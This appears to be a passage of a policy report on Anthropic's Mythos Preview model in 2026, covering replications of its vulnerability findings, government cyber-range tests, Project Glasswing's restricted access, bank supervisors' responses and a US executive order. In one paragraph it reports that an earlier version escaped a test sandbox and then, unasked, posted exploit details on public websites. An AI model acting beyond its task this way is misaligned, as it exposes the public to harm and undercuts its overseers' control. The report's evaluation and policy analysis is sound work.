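Within days, the security company AISLE published results that seemed to refute Anthropic's claims. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the code containing Anthropic's showcase flaws to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. Many sceptics cited the result, among them Schneier and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models.

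Fort had made the task much easier, though. He gave each model the function that contained the flaw and told it what the function did and where its data came from, whereas Mythos Preview had started from the source code of the whole system. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight models explained it fully, even though the prompt directed them to the operation that went wrong. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not show open models finding and weaponising the flaw from start to finish.

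A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort tested six models on the repaired code, three times each, and published the result. In 12 of the 18 runs, the models claimed the code was still vulnerable, and only one model was right every time. If a tool raised false alarms that often on all sound code, a search of 1,000 functions would produce more than 600 of them. Recently repaired code is probably harder to judge than ordinary code, so the true number would be lower, but the test shows why "eight out of eight" means little without the false-alarm rate.

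The code-scanning company Semgrep tried something closer to Anthropic's method. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that the models came closer when the prompt named the function, but that none reliably picked out the right problem unless the prompt described how the flaw worked.

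AISLE later built a pipeline that narrowed the search automatically and found the FreeBSD flaw again with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, for under $100. *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent attempt to repeat this with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run found it among many false positives.

Cheap models can therefore find at least one of the flaws Anthropic highlighted if someone builds a good system around them and sorts through the false positives. This weakens any claim that only Mythos Preview could have found it. However, everyone who repeated the search knew that a serious flaw was there and what kind it was. Nobody in these tests rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw without heavy prompting or got a small model to build a working exploit.

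### Tests by the British government and others

AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and published its results in April. It ran the model ten times on its 32-step range, and the model took over the whole network in three attempts. No model had done so before. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in six out of ten attempts.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. With three successes in ten, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%, and with six it is 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, but its true success rate could be as high as 31%.

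Average progress per attempt is more informative than the number of completed runs because it uses every run. The April version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The newer version also completed AISI's second range, which simulates an industrial site, in three of ten attempts; the April version had never completed it. AISI had cautioned in April that this failure did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

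Part of the public argument over Mythos Preview came from confusion between these versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an AI research institute's review of the public evidence, explains that several early comparisons used a preliminary version, which was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some sceptics were therefore right about the preliminary version, but Anthropic's partners in Glasswing had received the stronger one on 7 April.

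Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that the stronger version of Claude Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't establish how far apart the two models were. Several of the benchmarks came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

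ExploitBench separates them much more clearly. It uses 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, with standard security protections switched on. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code, on 16 to 18 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. This also partly answers the objection about Firefox, because success on at least 16 different flaws cannot come from just two bugs. However, outsiders can inspect less of the evidence for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found full records of the other models' runs online, but had to take the results for Mythos Preview from the benchmark's website.

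Mythos Preview also outperformed two other models on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. It completed 29.2% of the benchmark's multi-stage scenarios, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, and none for GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

These results support the claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance at building exploits and carrying out multi-stage attacks. They don't show that it could do the same against well-defended networks. AISI's ranges had no defenders, and Anthropic reported in the system card that the model found no new way out of an outside tester's harder sandbox, which was properly configured and fully patched.

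### Repairs at Mozilla and elsewhere

Evidence about the model's ability to find flaws, rather than exploit them, comes mainly from organisations that used it on their own software. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* reported that Mozilla's Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview.

People have read too much into that number. It counts repaired bugs, and many bugs would be useless to an attacker unless combined with others. According to the forum essay, Firefox received 423 security fixes that April, so Mythos Preview accounted for 64% of them. Mozilla credited the month's results to the model "and other AI models". The April total exceeded Mozilla's fixes from the previous 15 months combined, which makes the results hard to dismiss as mere publicity. But Mozilla was also searching much harder than before, and the count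 doesn't show how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from the greater effort. The older model, Opus 4.6, had already found 112 confirmed bugs in the earlier search.

By contrast, Mythos Preview found little in curl, a widely installed program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, expected a long list of flaws but got one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives, by Epoch AI's count. According to the forum essay, he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more or better flaws than earlier AI tools had, and he called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

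Curl is an unusual case because several other AI tools had already scanned it and found a dozen or more vulnerabilities. When few flaws remain, most of what any tool reports will be wrong, even if it rarely makes mistakes. Four out of five of Mythos Preview's reports were wrong, but Stenberg's team thought the number of false positives was low. The result more likely means that existing tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find in curl. A large browser that changes constantly has far more left to find.

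A surge of critical repairs had appeared by June, though in mid-April one commenter on Schneier's blog had objected that there was none. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had entered in the standard public register. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the count to keep growing because recording a flaw takes time.

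The increase supports Anthropic's claim that important software contained many serious undiscovered flaws. It is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding them. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI was funding similar searches. An increase in spending that large will turn up more bugs with almost any competent tool.

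### The case for distrust

Critics argue that four points together give the public good reason to discount Anthropic's claims. They say that Anthropic profits when people believe its model is dangerously powerful, that outsiders could not examine the model, that Anthropic chose which successes to show, and that it did not show what other tools would have found with the same effort.

Anthropic has an undisputed commercial interest, since it sells AI models to the same kind of company that joined Glasswing, and free credits are a common way to win customers. That alone does not make its claims false, and the critics had interests too. AISLE sells a competing product that can run on many models, and Fort's main conclusion was that the system around the model matters more than the model. Schneier relied on AISLE's test when he called Mythos "marketing hype" in a video, and the forum essay notes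 that he appears from LinkedIn to be an adviser to the company.

Anthropic also published material that doesn't fit well with the charge of hype, though some of it could still serve as advertising. In the system card, for example, Anthropic described an earlier version of the model that had broken out of a test computer on instruction, emailed the researcher in charge, and then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. It is harder to see how Anthropic's next admission would help sales: when it first let staff use these earlier versions, it had not been aware of how much risk they posed. If a company can underestimate its own model in this way, outsiders need to check for understated risks as well as exaggerated claims.

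The complaint about access was fair for the general public and most researchers, but some outsiders did test the model. AISI tested it, as did the security company XBOW. XBOW judged it a "major advance" in finding candidate vulnerabilities when the model could read the source code. Palo Alto Networks estimated that in under three weeks, Mythos Preview and other frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing. Stenberg's verdict on curl shows that access did not guarantee praise. Still, all of these testers needed Anthropic's permission, and several were its partners. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic researchers, none of which Anthropic's choice of partners could replace. They did not ask for the model's general release.

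Anthropic had a good reason for being selective in its examples, since it could describe only flaws that had already been repaired. Carlini and colleagues maintained that these were among the simplest. But Anthropic could have published how many reports the contractors had rejected, and how it had picked the 198, without exposing any unrepaired flaws. Schneier and Lie also pointed to a gap in the kind of software examined. Models tend to do best on widely used programs like those they trained on, so results from browsers and Linux are weak evidence about medical devices or regional banking systems. A novice using the model might pose less of a threat to those systems, but a specialist could supply the knowledge it lacks.

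The missing baseline is the critics' strongest point, but it applies much more to finding flaws than to exploiting them. Direct comparisons for exploits were available from the first day, and ExploitBench later confirmed a wide gap. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws that could still distinguish the best models. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

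One of Anthropic's tests fits that conclusion. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the crashes on five levels. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels. Opus 4.6 caused between a quarter and a half as many, depending on whether its counts for those two levels overlap. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 reached it on none.

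The equal number of runs makes this a fairer comparison than Mozilla's total, although each run of the newer model costs more. The comparison suggests that Glasswing's members could have found many of the same flaws with an older model and a large enough budget. They would have had much more trouble using it to turn those flaws into working attacks, and the newer model's ability to do so was Anthropic's best reason for holding it back.

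## April and May 2026: financial supervisors and the question of who gets access

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to an urgent closed-door meeting about the model. According to press reports cited in a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were defending their systems.

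Finance officials could move quickly because bank supervisors could already inspect banks, demand plans from them and penalise them for neglecting security. Nobody in government had comparable powers over Anthropic, since the federal reporting duty had lapsed and the EU could not yet enforce its AI Act against developers like it. Officials also had reason to worry about banks in particular. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* explains that banks depend on a handful of cloud providers, so a flaw at one provider could hit many banks at once.

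### Warnings, requests and orders

That spring, finance officials mostly issued warnings and reminders of existing rules. The Washington meeting gave the banks no new legal duties.

In Britain, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said in mid-April that Mythos might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", and that regulators urgently had to work out how far it could really find and exploit flaws. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published a joint statement with the Bank of England and Treasury telling financial firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks. A closing note says they did not intend to introduce new expectations,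 but Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA will apply its existing rules. Firms may therefore find it harder to defend slow patching, even though they cannot breach the statement itself.

Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), was blunter in a letter on 30 April to all the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. Most of the letter concerned the firms' own use of AI, which APRA had reviewed in late 2025, but APRA also named Mythos as a potential source of greater cyber threats. It said it would take stronger supervisory action, and "where appropriate, pursue enforcement", against firms that failed to control AI risks. It based this warning on prudential standards already in force. On 8 May the markets regulator, ASIC (2026), called on all its licensees to strengthen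 their defences urgently.

The euro area's response began on 13 May, when Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's (ECB) supervisory board, called Mythos "a game-changer in cybersecurity" in the ECB interview *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026). ActuIA's *AI & Banks* reports that the ECB then summoned banks to discuss the subject in the last week of May. The ECB took its firmest step on 7 July, when the board's chair, Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, told the chief executives of banks under its direct supervision to submit an action plan by 31 October.

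Buch's letter comes closest to an instruction. It is based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding EU law on financial firms' computer systems, and it set a deadline and said supervisors would monitor each bank's progress. However, Buch offered the specific actions in the annex only "for consideration". Elderson had made a similar distinction in his interview between binding law and supervisors' expectations, which explain how the ECB interprets that law. A bank could therefore choose different measures, but it could hardly avoid sending a plan.

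On the same day, the EU published a formal warning adopted on 25 June by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the financial system as a whole. The warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), asks authorities to take the danger into account but places no direct duty on any bank. Canada's government also published guidance on frontier AI, which Buch listed as a reference for banks along with advice from Singapore, Australia and Britain.

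### Regulating the defender

Supervisors everywhere asked for much the same things, and Buch's annex has the most detail. Banks should list their equipment and software, including open-source components, and protect whatever faces the internet first. They should patch faster, replace systems that no longer receive updates, and rehearse for rapid attacks that exploit several unknown flaws. They should also check whether their suppliers can keep up, since a bank remains fully accountable for services it outsources. Sullivan & Cromwell made similar recommendations and noted that none was new.

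All this assumes that a patch exists. Before a bank is safe from a flaw in widely used software, someone has to confirm that the report is real, the maintainer has to write a patch, and the bank has to test and install it. Bank supervisors control only the last step, though they have some influence over suppliers through banks' contracts.

Anthropic's own figures show a backlog of unpatched flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, the company estimated that it had reported 530 high-severity or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. It had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to write patches. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a lower rate of 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, a total that must include less serious ones. Both counts are early, since maintainers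 usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches.

Banks normally test each patch before installing it, because a faulty one can bring down a payment system. The European Systemic Risk Board warned that too many critical patches at once might force banks either to stay exposed or to cut testing and risk outages. For example, a bank that can test and install 100 critical patches a month but receives 150 would fall 50 further behind each month. It could catch up only by adding staff, automating, testing less or deciding which patches can wait.

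The ECB's own advice was somewhat inconsistent. Elderson wanted banks to fix even minor flaws "right away", because Mythos could combine several of them into a serious attack. That is a sensible response to the threat, but it adds to the backlog of fixes. Two months later Buch put more weight on deciding what to fix first. She also postponed the ECB's annual IT questionnaire from September to February 2027 to let banks concentrate on the work, tacitly acknowledging that supervision takes up the time of the same scarce staff.

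Rules for defenders therefore achieve the most where they do not depend on patches. Dividing a network into separate segments, limiting what each account can do and keeping good logs make an intruder's job harder after a break-in. Tested backups shorten the damage. These measures work even against flaws nobody has found yet, whichever model finds them, but they take a long time to put in place. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The ECB's deadline fell about a month before the early end of that range, and banks only had to produce a plan by then.

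### How Project Glasswing worked

Restricted access was meant to allow time for this work. Anthropic itself chose the roughly 50 initial members of Project Glasswing, mainly organisations that build or maintain software that many others rely on. JPMorganChase and Morgan Stanley were among the financial members, and Goldman Sachs told investors in mid-April that it also had the model. Members ran the model on their own systems and repaired the flaws it found. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the lessons within 90 days.

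Around the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. It cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) had reported on 17 April that the administration wanted wider access for itself.

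No law required Anthropic to ask permission, but it expanded access only on 2 June, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. It added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. Officials may have had a good deal of influence over who got access, but neither side said publicly how they settled the disagreement.

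According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose the new members, which came from more than 15 countries, because a successful attack on the software of any of them could be catastrophic. For most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's "security requirements", which the announcement does not list. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check the list against the criteria. However, 9to5Mac's *Project Glasswing is growing ahead of Mythos-class model releases* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that they included Samsung and NATO.

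A handful of people in a private online forum got around the restriction on Mythos on the day of the announcement and were still using the model regularly two weeks later, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. The users reportedly chose not to use the model for cybersecurity, but a state intelligence service would have. Every new member or contractor gives outsiders another possible way in, so a programme that grows from 50 organisations to 200 protects more software but becomes harder to secure.

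### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI built Trusted Access for Cyber, which it started in February, around checking users. A week after the Mythos announcement, it said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The model refuses fewer requests from applicants who prove who they are and that they do defensive work. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", a clear contrast with Glasswing.

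OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that existed by May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that refused fewer requests for tasks such as analysing malicious software and checking fixes. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was even more permissive and could help with authorised test attacks. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, and organisations could instead attest that their login systems did so. OpenAI had also warned that customers might face limits if they wanted it to keep no record of their requests, because it could not then watch for misuse.

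OpenAI's approach differed less from Anthropic's than the slogans suggest. OpenAI still chose who could use its most permissive models and wrote the rules for everyone else. It meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more willing to help than GPT-5.5 but did not intend it to be much more capable, whereas Anthropic was withholding a more capable model, which had far outscored GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. OpenAI's openness in April and May is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic could safely have done the same.

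### The head start and its critics

Anthropic justified Glasswing by arguing that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing a model like Mythos, so a general release would have taken away defenders' head start. Anthropic said that by 22 May members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. According to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026), Reuters reported that large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found.

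Banks without access to Mythos also benefit from it. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a bank in Milan gets the patch as soon as a bank in New York does. But large banks also run a lot of their own software, often decades old, which nobody else will scan for them. Exclusion harms the Milan bank because it can't use Mythos to check that code, as the New York bank can.

Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, objected to concentrating knowledge of such systems in a few companies, arguing that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". IBM was not a member of the coalition. CrowdStrike, a security company and founding member, defended the arrangement. Both positions match the companies' interests. The doubts of Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, deserve more attention because he raised them even though his organisation belonged to the coalition. He warned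 that attackers might gain an early advantage and that access should not go only to "the few with the cash and the headcount".

Thomas's argument is stronger for sharing knowledge about the model than for sharing the model itself. Anthropic could have let more independent researchers test its claims without giving Mythos to everyone. Zemlin's complaint is harder to answer. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and 200 members is at most one in 500 of those. A head start for so few makes sense only if their repairs protect the rest, and in May those repairs were running late.

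### The banks left outside

Elderson complained in May that only a limited number of organisations in the United States had received the model and that euro area banks had no access. He told the banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" and suggested that they use existing AI tools and watch what banks with access chose to fix. ActuIA relayed a report that talks between the EU and Anthropic had stalled by 22 May, and noted that DORA gives European banks no right to a foreign company's model. The restrictions still excluded euro area banks after the June expansion, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026).

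Anthropic's published criteria do not obviously explain this, since three large American banks had the model in April and several euro area banks are also large enough to disrupt the financial system if they fail. The European Systemic Risk Board treated unequal access as a financial danger in itself and called for measures to give the EU "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models. It also argued that if only some countries or kinds of institution got access, the gap would reappear inside Europe's single market.

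Australian officials had similar worries. Therese McCarthy Hockey of APRA called frontier AI a "sovereign access risk", meaning that Australian banks might depend on tools that a foreign government or company could withhold. In June, Cyber Daily's *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights* (2026) reported that APRA had asked the major lenders to share tools and insights with smaller rivals. Sharing helps with common software and methods, but it cannot reveal what is wrong with a small lender's own systems.

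### How far officials relied on Anthropic

When Bessent and Powell met the banks, almost all the public evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic, which said it had already been discussing the model's cyber abilities with the US government. AISI published its test results six days later. The officials may also have had classified information or private tests, but neither the timing nor the press accounts show that they did.

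By mid-May more evidence was available, including AISI's range tests and Mozilla's repairs. JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had told analysts that Mythos "shows a lot more vulnerabilities need to be fixed". His bank was a partner of Anthropic, but it also had good reason not to advertise weaknesses in banking software. On 22 May Anthropic published some of the totals that critics had wanted in April. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software, all of which the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical.

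Some official statements still went further than this evidence. The European Systemic Risk Board described frontier models as able to carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems", but omitted AISI's caveat that its test ranges had no defenders. The British authorities said that current models exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and cited no test. Bailey had been more careful in April, when he treated the extent of the capability as something regulators still had to establish.

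The exaggeration did little harm to defensive planning. Banks needed inventories, faster patching and tested backups even if Mythos was half as good as Anthropic claimed, and overreacting mainly meant diverting staff and rushing a few patches. The model's real advantage mattered much more to the dispute over access. If older models could find most of the same flaws, as the comparisons in April suggested, European banks had lost less than their supervisors feared. Without Mythos, they could not compare it with an older model on the same banking software. In its April letter, APRA had criticised company boards for relying too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries. Apart from such material, supervisors in Frankfurt had little to go on except AISI's published tests and whatever the American banks chose to share.

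## May and June 2026: the US executive order on covered frontier models

The US government had closer dealings with Anthropic than the supervisors in Frankfurt did, but it too relied on developers' cooperation to examine models before release. Its testing centre, CAISI, said by early May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). Participation was voluntary, and the administration had shown little wish to change that. In December 2025, Trump had signed an order against state AI laws.

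### From drug approval to a voluntary draft

Mythos changed the discussion inside the White House. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which new models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States, so Hassett was describing licensing.

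His colleagues did not agree on this. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily show new models to the government first, according to TechCentral.ie. The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* reports that some officials wanted mandatory vetting of every new model, while others wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. Outside the government, Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to require testing.

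Supporters of a voluntary approach had won by 20 May, when Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described a draft under which companies would offer advanced models to the government for up to 90 days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, added that the draft postponed deciding what to do if testers found a model dangerous. The signed order also leaves this undecided.

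### The withdrawal and the signing

The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March but still advised the president. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken with Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

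Sacks reportedly argued that companies already cooperated, that federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme would eventually become mandatory. The objection about delay was serious, because if a company actually waited 90 days, its rivals could release several models. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete grows by about 55% in 90 days, compared with 16% in 30 days.

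Published accounts of Trump's motives conflict and rest largely on anonymous sources. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the whole leaked draft and cites a report that the White House called off the event because too few chief executives could come.

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds only two notable changes from the May draft. The government's window shrank from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the commerce secretary was added to the officials to consult. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter window and a voluntary framework. But the leaked draft was already voluntary and already disclaimed licensing, so if Sacks won those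 points, he did so before the cancellation. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war".

### Who decides what is covered

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is the official text of Executive Order 14409. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had the same deadline to develop a voluntary framework for developers of such models, but the framework was still unpublished after that date.

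The order does not define a covered frontier model any further. Its threshold depends on how a model performs in tests, so developers cannot calculate in advance whether a model will cross it, as they could under the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the decisive role. After describing the threshold, the order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others in the Department of War. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reads it as giving the NSA the final say over which models qualify. This is the practical reading because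 the order names nobody else to designate a model.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that the role this section gives Wiles, the chief of staff, puts political judgement ahead of technical expertise. The order's wording is milder than that suggests, because the agencies must consult her "through the National Cyber Director" and she is not among the officials named for the determination itself.

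### What the 30 days cover

Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It could then give the government access to it for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It could also work with officials to select "trusted partners" that would get the model early, to help make critical infrastructure such as power and water more secure.

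The order counts the 30 days back from the day developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Public release comes after a period of partner access that has no set length. Many accounts wrongly describe the 30 days as a review before public release, including the introduction to *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council. The May draft counted its 90 days the same way as the order, so the delay before public release could have been considerably longer than the headlines implied.

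The order doesn't define a trusted partner or set criteria for choosing one. It also doesn't state what officials may do with the model during their 30 days, or whether their access ends when the partners' access begins.

### The clause on licensing

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Sacks said publicly that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The clause is weaker than he described, because it stops an agency from citing Section 3 as its authority for licensing but doesn't limit powers that other laws already give the government. Congress or a later president could also change the policy. A developer could not sue to enforce the clause, because the order's closing provisions create no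 rights against the government.

Trump gave up little by including it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that he could not lawfully have imposed licensing through this order anyway, because the order cites no statute that would support it, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

### The defensive half

The order's strictest requirements apply to the government itself. Within 30 days, by 2 July, the officials responsible for national security and military networks had to prioritize defending them. CISA had to issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. Other officials had to look for grant money for AI tools that find vulnerabilities and, within 60 days, expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

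The Treasury also had until 2 July to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered to take part. It would coordinate searches for flaws so that teams did not interfere with each other, confirm reported flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. This comes closer to tackling that spring's backlog of unpatched flaws than anything bank supervisors could do, but the clearinghouse can't shorten the backlog much unless someone pays for more programmers to write and test patches.

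Funding was in doubt from the start. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Sara Ann Brackett, one of the Atlantic Council contributors, pointed out that the country's existing clearinghouse, the National Vulnerability Database, already had a historically high backlog, insufficient funding and a mandate that overlapped with CISA's.

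The order's choice of the Treasury to run a national repair campaign puzzled people in the industry, because CISA and NIST usually do this work. Bessent's prominence since the April meeting with the banks is one likely explanation. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests another, that the Treasury may be one of the few parts of the government with capacity left after deep cuts to its cybersecurity workforce.

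CISA must also make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This addresses the complaint that Project Glasswing served organisations that had money and staff. But the order cannot make a developer supply its model, and a rural hospital with one overworked technician may be unable to act on what the model finds. Safa Shahwan Edwards, also of the Atlantic Council, saw no matching investment in training. Ferren adds that neglected basic precautions put many such operators in more danger than any flaw AI might discover.

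Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud, and creates no new offences. It may help victims get attention from investigators, but it does little about attackers whom American police cannot reach.

### An imaginary model under the order

Suppose the framework works exactly as the order describes, and a developer finishes training a model on 1 September 2026. The developer's own tests suggest that the model is unusually good at building exploits.

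The developer first decides whether to ask the government if the model is covered. It can choose not to ask, and nothing in the order then stops it from releasing the model the same day. If it asks, the NSA tests the model. The order sets no time limit for testing, so this example assumes ten days. On 11 September the NSA tells the developer that its model is above the threshold.

That answer alone does not oblige the developer to hand the model over for the longer examination. The developer can refuse, or offer two weeks, since 30 days is the maximum. If it agrees to all 30, officials have until 11 October to study what the model can do and prepare their own networks. If they find that the model can take over a well-defended network, they can ask the developer to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards, but the developer can decline both requests.

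Next, the company can choose partners with officials, choose them alone, as Anthropic did in April, or skip this stage. Suppose the company and officials jointly choose hospitals, banks and software makers, which get the model on 11 October and have 45 days to find and repair flaws. The company then releases the model to everyone on 25 November, again without needing permission.

If the company had given its partners the same 45 days but left the government out, it could have released the model on 16 October. Participation delayed the release by 40 days, and with the full 90 days in the May draft, the release date would have been 24 January 2027. The delay could be shorter, because a company can continue its own safety tests while officials conduct theirs. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing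 for the 30 days in their release schedules. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not mention any consequences for declining.

### A government test in place of a company's rating

Under the order, officials could assess a model like Mythos themselves if its developer agreed, rather than rely on the company's account. A former federal official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026) said companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier government tests, explaining what they expected the model to do. The official said the government now felt ready to use the tool on its own.

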